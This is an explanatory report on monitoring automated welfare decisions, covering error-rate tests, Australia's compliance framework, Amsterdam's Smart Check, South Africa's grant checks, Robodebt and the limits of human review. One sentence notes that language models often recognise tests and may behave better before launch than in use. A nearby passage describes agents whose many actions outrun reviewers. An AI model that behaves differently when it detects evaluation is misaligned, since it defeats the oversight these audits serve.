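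A sample without errors only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random files is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean sample. If 400 files contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 0.75 per cent, which could still be 375 people a month. If the sample includes 20 seasonal workers and none of their files contains an error, the rate among seasonal workers is probably below about 15 per cent.

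### Tests for people who check every day

Officials with a live dashboard will look at it more than once a month, and most statistical tests are unsuitable for such frequent checks. A test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, repeated every month on new data, has a 46 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Repeatedly rerunning a test on the same dataset as it grows also raises the risk above 5 per cent.

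*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests, which let an auditor monitor incoming data continually and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the system is working normally. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, no matter when the gambler stops. If the gambler makes a lot of money anyway, the claim is probably false.

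*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the formal version. The gambler's capital is an *e-process*: if the claim holds, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at €20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent risk of sounding falsely, however often anyone checks.

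In the worked example, the gambler bets on an error rate of 3 per cent against the claimed 2 per cent. Each wrongful refusal multiplies the capital by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each correct one by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. A month with 8 errors roughly halves the capital, while a month with 12 multiplies it by 2.4. Four months with 12 errors each turn €1 into about €35, so the alarm sounds during the fourth month.

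The betting test is faster than the cumulative sum only if the fault is present when the test begins. During a good year the gambler's capital shrinks to about a hundredth of a cent, and it would then need ten extra months at the higher error rate to recover. The cumulative sum avoids this because it never falls below zero. With *k* at 9.87 instead of 10, it would track the logarithm of the gambler's capital if that capital were topped up to €1 whenever it fell below that amount. These top-ups remove the lifetime guarantee, so a cumulative sum will eventually give a false alarm. An agency might sensibly run a cumulative sum permanently and start a new betting test after each major release.

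The guarantee in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* also holds when auditors change their sampling as results come in. If two of the first errors involve seasonal workers, the auditor can sample more seasonal workers' files next. Changing the sample this way would bias an ordinary test.

For comparisons between groups, *Auditing Fairness by Betting* provides a test that will detect any real difference if it runs long enough, which can be a very long time, and gives limits on how long this should take on average. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which tests whether a model stays within a permitted gap between groups, found that results become ambiguous when the true gap is close to the limit. This is because smaller differences take many more files to detect. In the worked example, distinguishing an error rate of 2.1 per cent from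 2 per cent takes nearly a hundred times as many files as distinguishing 3 per cent from 2 per cent. Measures that compare only people with the same right answer, such as eligible people in each group, were also harder to test in the experiments.

These methods cannot make up for missing information. Somebody still has to establish what the correct decisions were, and *Auditing Fairness by Betting* acknowledges that choosing what to audit, getting the data and keeping auditors independent are separate problems.

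### An error rate below 0.01 per cent

Deloitte argued that a detected error rate of less than 0.01 per cent did not justify suspending all of Australia's penalties for job-seekers. It compared the 1,326 people harmed by known defects over five years with the more than 640,000 cases the system handles, then compared the result with human error rates in manual data processing. The argument appears in the September 2025 edition of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). A corrected edition replaced it in February 2026.

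The review does not show the calculation, and it gives the period in which the system handles 640,000 cases as "per month" in one passage and "per quarter average per month" in another. The first three rows below cover the possible readings. The last three count only financial penalties, the decisions that the defects affected. They use figures from documents that DEWR released under freedom of information law, which list 1,760 wrongful penalties and give the normal volume as about 5,800 payment reductions and 500 cancellations a year. The defects lasted about six years, from July 2018 to June 2024.

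| What counts as a case | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, once | 640,000 | 1,326 people | 0.21% |
| Each person, every quarter for five years | 12.8 million | 1,326 people | 0.0104% |
| Each person, every month for five years | 38.4 million | 1,326 people | 0.0035% |
| Each financial penalty over six years | About 37,800 | 1,760 | 4.7% |
| Payment reductions only | About 34,800 | 1,278 | 3.7% |
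| Cancellations only | About 3,000 | 482 | 16% |

Only the monthly count gives a rate clearly below 0.01 per cent. On that count, a person who spent five years in the system without a penalty adds 60 correct results, while a person who wrongly lost several payments adds one error. Most people could not have been affected by these defects because they were never close to receiving a penalty. The Australian Council of Social Service's *Analysis of Targeted Compliance Framework Data Q1 2024* (2024) counted 606,760 people with obligations in the first quarter of 2024 and only 1,920 financial penalties.

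The recount is rough because the annual volume comes from a 2024 briefing, and earlier years may have differed, particularly since the government paused obligations during the pandemic. If the 2024 quarter was typical, the overall rate would be about 3.8 per cent. If penalties were in force for only five of the six years, it would be 5.6 per cent.

The number of errors is uncertain too. In September 2023 DEWR told its minister that the first defect alone had caused 3,484 wrongful penalties, but it later reduced this figure to 1,615. According to the briefing, about half of the 3,484 penalties would have been correct if the software had measured time in the Penalty Zone as the policy required. That may account for much of the reduction, and it shows that the error count depends on a judgement about the rules.

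Even so, every plausible estimate puts the error rate for penalties hundreds of times higher than 0.01 per cent. That removes most of the software's apparent advantage over people. Deloitte cited human error rates of 5 to 6.5 per cent, from research on spreadsheets.

All these figures cover only errors that somebody found. The detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that are found, so an agency that never looked would have a detected rate of zero. Deloitte found that the department had discovered every known defect reactively, had no proactive checks covering all outcomes, and probably had further unnoticed defects. By the rule of 3/*n*, the department would have had to re-decide about 30,000 random cases and find no errors to show that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent.

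The count also left out the 985 unlawful cancellations, which DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) listed separately. The error rate for that type of decision was 100 per cent. The 985 may overlap with the 482 in the table, so the two figures cannot be added.

Random samples of penalties would have exposed the defects early. If 4.7 per cent of penalties were wrong, a sample of 50 penalties had a 91 per cent chance of including at least one wrong penalty, compared with less than 0.2 per cent for 50 cases drawn from the monthly caseload. DEWR later explained that pauses for bushfires, floods and the pandemic had kept the first defect from showing in its data. Pauses do interrupt trends, but an official could have recalculated one person's time in the Penalty Zone without trend data. The department did review people's compliance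 history, but only when they entered the zone, which was too early to show that the software later failed to let them out.

Payment suspensions are far more common than penalties. Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* counted nearly 350,000 in the first quarter of 2025. If one in 200 were wrong, that quarter would have produced about as many errors as all the wrongful penalties in six years. ACOSS found that officials and providers upheld 26 per cent of the notices for missed appointments with providers, the step before a suspension. The software sends these notices before anyone has heard the person's reasons, so the other 74 per cent were not all its mistakes, but they make it hard to assume that errors in suspensions are rare.

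The low rate was therefore not a reason against suspending the framework. That does not settle whether to suspend all of it, because Deloitte also relied on the department's legal duty to run the scheme and called for urgent safeguards while it continued. The recount most strongly supports pausing cancellations, which had the highest error rate and did the most damage to each person.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

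Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for fairness far more thoroughly than most governments do, but the model's results still changed once it was in use. Smart Check selected social assistance applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened from the city's code, documents and test results.

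The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, which did not include gender or nationality, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It was trained on files from past investigations. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. In a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, this share was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7 per cent for Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as high for applicants with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones. The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The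 difference between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared.

From June to August 2023, the retrained model screened all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city investigated more people instead of fewer, and each investigation was barely more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the project in November.

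Amsterdam had listed its pre-pilot bias analysis in the Algorithm Register as one of the advantages of the new approach. Anyone relying on that entry would have been reading about results that no longer held.

Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of the deterioration. The threshold was probably too low, which would account for the extra investigations and would have been easy to correct. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The percentages come without margins of error, so chance may have played some part. The standard for a right answer may also have changed. Human investigators supplied the labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation, and investigators may judge a real application differently from one in a trial.

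Monitoring results depend on which measure of error an agency uses. In the first trial, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but 39.6 per cent of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent of flags on non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally cannot have equal error rates for them on every measure. An agency should therefore choose its measures before launch, so that nobody under pressure can later pick one that has not changed and ignore those that have.

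Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports this view, which is a strong argument for short pilots with close measurement. The argument is even stronger for systems built on language models. These models often identify a situation as a probable test, so their good behaviour before launch is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

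The pilot's model screened every application, so the city could no longer compare it with the caseworkers it had replaced. The city could have avoided this by leaving a random fifth of applications to caseworkers alone and checking whether their errors shifted in the same direction that summer. A similar shift would have suggested that the applicants or the investigators' standards had changed, while the absence of one would have suggested a problem with the model.

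## Harms that build up across many decisions

A monthly sample can estimate what share of a system's decisions are wrong. But because each sampled file covers a single decision, the sample doesn't show whether the errors affect different people each month or the same people repeatedly. An agency that carefully checks decisions one at a time can therefore miss cumulative harm, which is serious harm made up of effects that look small or acceptable separately.

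### Twenty-six payments a year

Suppose a benefit is paid every fortnight, and each of the year's 26 payments has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly stopped. If the errors are independent, a claimant has a 77 per cent chance (0.99^26) of receiving all 26 payments and a 23 per cent chance of losing at least one. Among 100,000 claimants, that means about 26,000 wrongful stops affecting about 23,000 people.

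Errors often aren't independent. If a claimant's file still lists an old job, the software can wrongly stop one payment after another. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants have such a file, and the software wrongly stops half of their payments and nobody else's. The error rate per payment is still 1 per cent, but the consequences are very different from those of errors spread across all claimants.

| Where the errors fall (100,000 claimants) | Wrongful stops a year | People who lose at least one payment | People who lose three or more |
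|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on everyone | 26,000 | 23,000 | 220 |
| On half the payments of 2 per cent of claimants | 26,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| On every payment of 1 per cent of claimants | 26,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Many people can borrow enough to cover one missed payment, but few can cover 13 or 26. A manager who counts only the people affected would miss this difference and might prefer the last row. A random sample of payments would look the same in all three cases, with about one error in 100 files. To tell the cases apart, the agency has to follow the same person from one payment to the next. After one wrongful stop, the chance that the next payment is also wrongly stopped is 1 per cent in the first case, 50 per cent in the second and 100 per cent in the third.

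Some systems add up events by design. Under Australia's demerit points, for example, a few wrongly recorded absences can together cost somebody a payment.

Decisions about South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant include both scattered and repeated errors. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, and about 8 million adults with little or no income now receive R370 (about US$23) a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) says it decides eligibility separately each month, so a person can qualify in March but not in April. Its software checks whether more than R624 reached the applicant's bank account that month and whether other government databases contain signs of income or support.

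A one-off loan from a cousin affects a single month, but irregular earnings can cause repeated rejections. Somebody who earns R1,000 every second month averages R500 a month, which is below the limit, but fails the bank check six times a year. The organisations that challenged the system in court argue, according to allAfrica, that one month's snapshot cannot show regular income. An outdated database entry can also lead to rejection every month until somebody removes it. Early in the pandemic, SASSA said that updating the unemployment-insurance database had allowed it to pay people it had previously declined.

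### Errors that gather in one group

Errors can also concentrate in a group without affecting any one member repeatedly. Suppose software wrongly stops 1,000 payments in a month. If the claimants live all over the country, most of them have relatives or neighbours who were paid and might lend them money. If they all live in one district with 3,000 claimants, many of the people they could borrow from have lost their payments too, and the local food bank gets hundreds of new visitors at once. The individual files would look the same in both cases.

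Rules that apply equally to everybody can have this effect. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found South Africa's automated bank check unconstitutional, partly because it ignored why money had arrived in an account, which disadvantages people who share an account with their family or hold money for somebody else. He also rejected the rule that people could apply only online, which excluded many people without a smartphone, computer skills or a reliable signal. A poor person in a rural area who shares a bank account may face all of these barriers, and testing each one separately would show only part of the problem.

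Totals can signal a problem without showing its cause. When new rules for the grant took effect in April 2022, applications fell within a month from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by a legal scholar whose organisation took part in the case, attributes the drop to the digital application process. But the rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the totals cannot show how many people the automated checks excluded. Figures by district and by reason for rejection could have helped separate the two effects.

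### Accurate databases, wrong answers

SASSA compares applicants with records from the tax authority, the student aid scheme, the unemployment insurance fund and the Department of Home Affairs. Suppose each source wrongly suggests income for 3 per cent of eligible people, the errors are independent, and any one match leads to rejection. Together, the checks reject 1 − 0.97^4, or 11.5 per cent, of eligible people, even though each database manager could truthfully report that the records were right for 97 per cent of them.

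Even a record that is correct for one agency's purposes can mislead another agency that uses it. The tax authority may have good reason to keep a former employee on its books, but SASSA wrongly treats the entry as a sign of current income. Both sides in the court case accepted that the databases were unreliable, but the government expected applicants to update their details themselves. Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.

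Two decisions by the same agency can interact too. The applicants in the case objected that the bank check counted payments within a household twice. If an uncle lends R700 to an unemployed woman and she passes R650 of it to her unemployed brother, both accounts have received more than the R624 limit, so the software rejects both siblings because of the same loan. A reviewer who opened either file alone would find a deposit above the limit and a correct calculation.

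In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a conceptual paper without data, Paz (2025) argues that regulators miss such harms when they classify each system's risk separately. Models, data and institutions can cause harm through their effects on each other, even when each seems acceptable alone. The South African databases fit this description well. But Paz goes too far in arguing that no refinement of risk assessment can solve the problem. An assessor who looked at all four databases together could have estimated their combined effect before launch with a one-line calculation.

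### When findings decide where to look next

An agency can find overpayments only in the households it investigates. If it then uses those findings to choose which households to investigate next, its data increasingly reflect its earlier choices.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software that sends police to areas where they have previously recorded crime. Its model has one officer, two areas and an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of area A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there the next day.

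If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls should settle at 50 per cent, but it settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and chance in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share will probably be close to 60 per cent, so an old imbalance in the records persists indefinitely.

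If the rates differ, the model exaggerates the difference. If the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, a proportionate split would send the officer to B on 52 per cent of days, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends the officer to B practically every day.

The runaway effect can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share would typically take about 13,000 visits to reach even 60 per cent, or more than 35 years of daily patrols. When the rates are this close, the imbalance in old records probably matters more than the runaway effect. The imbalance grows faster when the rates differ more. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, a proportionate split of patrols was 57 to 43, but the model, which gradually discounted old records, moved towards sending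 all patrols to the first neighbourhood. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

Suppose a benefits agency investigates 10,000 households a year. Half of its claimants rent their homes and half own them, and it has overpaid 10 per cent of each group. For some forgotten reason, renters account for 60 per cent of the overpayments in its records, so it directs 60 per cent of its investigations at them. It finds 600 overpayments among 6,000 renters and 400 among 4,000 owners. Renters again account for 60 per cent of the findings, which seems to confirm that the agency was right to focus on them. Meanwhile, it has investigated 5,400 correctly paid renters and only 3,600 correctly paid owners.

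An analyst could expose this mistake by dividing findings by investigations, which gives 10 per cent for both groups. A risk model such as the one at France's family benefits agency also uses rates rather than totals, so it avoids the crudest form of the loop. But if a model's estimate for owners is too low, the agency may stop investigating them and never collect the evidence that would correct it. An estimate that is too high leads to more investigations, which can reveal the error.

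Investigators can also bias the findings. If they expect to find something in a flagged file, they may search it longer and discover small mistakes they would have missed in another file. The rate of findings per investigation would then be misleading too.

### Random investigations

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding a share of each area's records equal to that area's share of patrols. If the officer goes to area A on 90 per cent of days, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. The benefits agency can get the same effect without discarding anything by dividing each group's findings by its share of the investigations. The false difference then disappears, because 600/0.6 for renters and 400/0.4 for owners both equal 1,000.

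To make this correction, the agency has to record each household's chance of selection when it makes the selection. The correction also fails for households that had no chance of selection, because they have no findings to adjust. The agency therefore needs to choose some households at random.

If the agency sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 annual investigations for households chosen at random, about 500 will involve renters and 500 owners. The difference between the two groups' overpayment rates would have a margin of error of almost four percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a model that treats renters as twice as risky when they are not. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 11 per cent would take about 15,000 random investigations in each group, or roughly 30 years at this pace. Investigators should not know whether a household was selected at random or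 by the model, because they may search the random files less thoroughly if they do.

Random investigations usually find fewer overpayments than a working model would, and they burden people whom nobody suspects. The agency can limit this burden by checking documents first and visiting homes only if it finds discrepancies. It would be hard to justify putting the whole burden on one group just because the agency had never checked the others.

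South Africa may have had a version of the loop in its budgeting. According to Twala's judgment, the fall in approvals led the National Treasury to cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion in 2023/24. The next budget was R33.6 billion. The Treasury told the court that it considered the previous year's spending, among other things. If the checks wrongly reject people, spending falls, which can look like lower need. Twala concluded that the agency had underspent because the rules kept eligible people out. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means but budgeted for 10.5 million. In its appeal, the Treasury defends the checks as safeguards against fraud and waste.

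### Linking records without building a new file on everyone

None of these patterns is visible until somebody connects records that agencies usually analyse separately.

| Pattern | Records to connect | Figure to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors | All decisions about one claimant, with later corrections | Share of wrongful stops followed by another within three months |
| Concentration in a group | Corrected decisions, district, type of household | Wrongful stops per 1,000 claimants in each group |
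| Interaction between agencies | One person's results at each agency, and the data the agencies exchanged | Rejections later traced to another agency's record |
| Feedback | Result of each investigation and the household's chance of selection | Overpayment rate in random investigations, by group |

The agency already keeps a file on each claimant, which is enough for the first row. Connecting records from several agencies, however, raises a serious privacy objection. A combined file might show somebody's income, studies, illnesses and family disputes. Officials could later use it to choose whom to investigate, and a claimant with many corrections might look suspicious even if they were all in the claimant's favour.

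Governments tend to find new uses for existing connections. The Institute for Economic Justice alleges in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has pushed SASSA to extend the same bank and database checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. The institute is a party to the case, so this is one side's account.

An agency rarely needs to connect everyone's records to find a pattern. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of claimants lose half their payments, so a random sample of 5,000 claimants would include about 100 of them. A national statistics office could replace names with codes, do the analysis and give the agencies only totals. The law could forbid anyone from using the connected records against an individual.

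Removing names permanently would protect privacy better, but then nobody could repay those 100 people. The statistics office should therefore keep the key to the codes and use it only to correct errors in a claimant's favour. People would still have to trust the office, and some may reasonably prefer that no connected file exist at all, which is possible for harms within a single agency.

### Why few appeals prove little

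Complaints and appeals can reveal faults that no sample would, because claimants know things that are not in their files. The number of successful appeals, however, is the product of three quantities:

successful appeals = wrongful decisions × share of the people affected who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

An agency that knows only how many appeals succeeded cannot tell how many people it wrongly refused. Twenty successful appeals could come from 40 wrongful refusals, if half the people appeal and everyone who appeals wins, or from 2,000, if 2 per cent appeal and half of those win.

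Many people assume the government has applied its rules correctly, so they don't appeal. Others can't understand the letter, miss the deadline, or worry that a dispute will draw attention to them. People are also less likely to appeal when the harm builds up in small amounts. Somebody who wrongly loses €15 a fortnight may not think one payment is worth the trouble, although the loss over a year is €390.

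In a survey reported in Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), 25 per cent of respondents who had never received the South African grant in its current form had not applied, although on average 70 per cent of those non-applicants were eligible in any given month. Some did not know how to apply (17.5 per cent) or had no device to apply with (14.6 per cent). Another 11.7 per cent thought they qualified but expected to be rejected. The survey asked about applications, but people also have to lodge appeals online, and those who never applied have no decision to appeal.

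### Appeals without new evidence in South Africa

The George Herald (2024) reported that the Department of Social Development had approved about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals against grant rejections. It also reported about 112,000 approvals in the last financial year, which would be nearer 1 per cent of the appeals if both numbers cover the same period.

The department saw this as a sign of accurate checks. Its director of appeals, quoted in The Citizen, said most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system call a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals a "massive red flag". If appeals fall after a comment like the director's, it could mean that decisions have improved or that people have given up.

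The appeal rules make the department's reading hard to accept. From August 2021, appellants could submit only evidence they had provided with their application, and the online application had no place for extra documents. Someone the software rejected because of an old employment record could appeal but could not send a letter from the former employer. The tribunal would usually see the same data that had led to the rejection and so reach the same decision.

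In their *Submission to DSD on SRD Amendments* (2022), the Institute for Economic Justice and SERI asked the department to accept new information on appeal. At the High Court hearing in 2024, the government's lawyers conceded that the process was too narrow. Judge Twala held the ban on new evidence unconstitutional and ordered the word "not" deleted from the sentence saying appellants "may not" submit it. He also struck down the database and bank checks.

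In March 2025, the High Court gave the government permission to appeal his order (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Institute for Economic Justice said in June 2026 that the government had appealed instead of carrying out the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Three months later, the parties were still waiting for a ruling (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

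At the August hearing, the state's advocate acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected (Damons 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). He overlooked the ban on new evidence, unless the department has changed that rule since the High Court case. He also warned that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". His concern about workload is reasonable, since ten million appeals at 20 minutes each would occupy about 2,000 officials for a year. But correcting the databases first would prevent many of those appeals, and the software could still make the initial decisions.

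No one knows how many people the checks wrongly reject. The applicants relied on a 2021 estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent, were wrongly rejected, which would account for almost all rejections at the time. The estimate was based on assumptions that employment data were one to two years out of date and that people often changed jobs, not on checks of individual cases, and Twala did not adopt it as a finding. If it was even roughly right, an appeal process that could correct the errors would have overturned far more than one or two rejections in 100. But appellants could not submit evidence that might have proved them right, so the low success rate does not show whether the estimate was wrong.

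### Robodebt's unpublished rulings

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won appeals on grounds that applied to thousands of others, but the scheme continued. Its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The software compared this average with the zero income the person had correctly reported from January and calculated a debt.

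From March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at this first level, and the government did not challenge the rulings at the next level, where they would have been more visible. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the software kept applying the same method to others. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.

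The tribunals' reasons mattered more here than the number of losses, since a handful of losses among hundreds of thousands of debts looks like a very good record. A ruling that cancels a debt because one payslip was missing may concern only one person, but a ruling that rejects the method of calculation casts doubt on every debt the method produced. Tribunals can publish such reasons without names, so that advisers and other claimants can use them.

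An agency can do the same sorting internally. After each successful appeal, an official asks whether the cause could have affected anyone else. If so, the official searches the records for other decisions that used the same rule or data source. In the housing example, one woman's appeal in July led the agency to about 340 other tenants who might have lost money.

To learn about people who do not appeal, the agency can look at the random sample of refusals it has re-decided. If 30 out of 200 were wrong, a low number of appeals suggests that many people who were wrongly refused are not appealing.

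## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer who notices a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out spares the claimant from having to appeal, and many wrongly refused people would never have appealed. Governments therefore often present a human check as the main safeguard on an automated decision system. How much the check protects claimants depends on the conditions in which the reviewer works.

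### What a useful check requires

In the housing example, the reviewer who upheld the woman's suspension had compared the software's figures only with the tax file they came from, which could reveal only a copying error. To find the real mistake, the reviewer would have needed independent evidence, in this case the April guidance, and time to read it. Reviewers also need the competence to recognise a wrong answer, the authority to change it, and confidence that disagreeing with the software won't harm their careers.

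The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Seven of them take these conditions for granted.

| Condition | Mistaken assumption | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Automation does not influence human judgement; explanations improve oversight | 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong |
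| Time | Reviewers are able to do the task | Advisers in Polish job centres could change the software's classification of job-seekers but had excessive workloads |
| Competence | Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| Authority | Reviewers may overrule the system; they have the means to do so | Some Polish managers discouraged or banned changes to the classification |
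| No penalty for disagreeing | Reviewers' intentions fit their role | Robodebt staff worked under targets for the number of debt notices, and many sent notices without proper review |

The other five beliefs are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, that it will refer unusual cases to a person, that a decision is not automated if somebody supervises it, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The belief about unusual cases is especially risky in welfare. Under rule 112, the woman's file was an ordinary case of income above the limit, so the software would not have referred it to anyone.

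Meeting most of the conditions may not be enough. A well-trained reviewer with plenty of time can do little if the software has no step for the decision. Australian officials, for example, had legal discretion over cancellations, but their software had no step for using it.

### Minutes per case

Suppose an agency has 400 reviewers who handle 12,000 cases a day, or 30 each. They work seven and a half hours, but meetings, messages and breaks take an hour and a half. That leaves 12 minutes per case, which is too little for a careful check. A careful check takes 15 minutes: three to read the claim and the output, five to compare the sources, four to check the rule against the guidance, and three to write reasons.

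If *R* reviewers have *T* minutes each to review *V* cases, they have *RT*/*V* minutes per case. If a careful check takes *d* minutes, they can carefully check at most a share *RT*/(*Vd*) of the cases. Faster software increases *V* without changing *R*, *T* or *d*, so this share falls.

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Share that 400 reviewers can check carefully | Reviewers needed to check every case carefully |
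|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 12 | 80% | 500 |
| 36,000 | 4 | 27% | 1,500 |
| 120,000 | 1.2 | 8% | 5,000 |

In four minutes, a reviewer can read the output and glance at the earnings, which is roughly what the woman's reviewer did. The agency's records would still show a human approval on every file. At 120,000 cases a day, the agency would do better to check one case in twelve properly and admit that nobody has reviewed the rest.

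Software agents make the problem worse because each case can involve many actions. An agent uses a language model to plan a step, carries it out with other software, and uses the result to plan the next one. In the housing agency, an agent might request a payslip, correct the household register, write to an employer and draft the decision. If it took 20 actions per case, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need ten minutes before considering the decision. A reviewer who read only the final draft might not learn that the agent had changed the register. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

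Governments may also have fewer people to check these decisions. According to Caputo, American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

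One group of 460 people decided without recommendations. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

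The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, than the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women, and those who used the fair model showed no gender gap. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still influenced the professionals enough to reverse the direction of the bias, and women lost out as a result.

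Participants in the experiment had no facts that the generic model lacked, and they could not phone an applicant or open a file. The experiment therefore tested their willingness to resist bad advice more than their ability to find errors. In interviews afterwards, they described themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer advice on when to override a system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that such staff receive data on their own performance and possible biases.

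Newer experiments also find that people make both kinds of mistake with automated advice, following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not measure the other form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. For example, an official may never open a file because the software raised no alert.

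The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An agency creates the same incentive to accept wrong outputs if an official can approve an output with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

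### Where people helped

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a model's recommendation when its risk score was wrong. The screeners answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20. Some scores were wrong because a fault made the database return zeros in place of real values. The paper compared the scores on the screen with those the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them, as they did for the highest scores.

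Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence about how screeners would handle large errors. But the screeners had evidence that the software lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records themselves.

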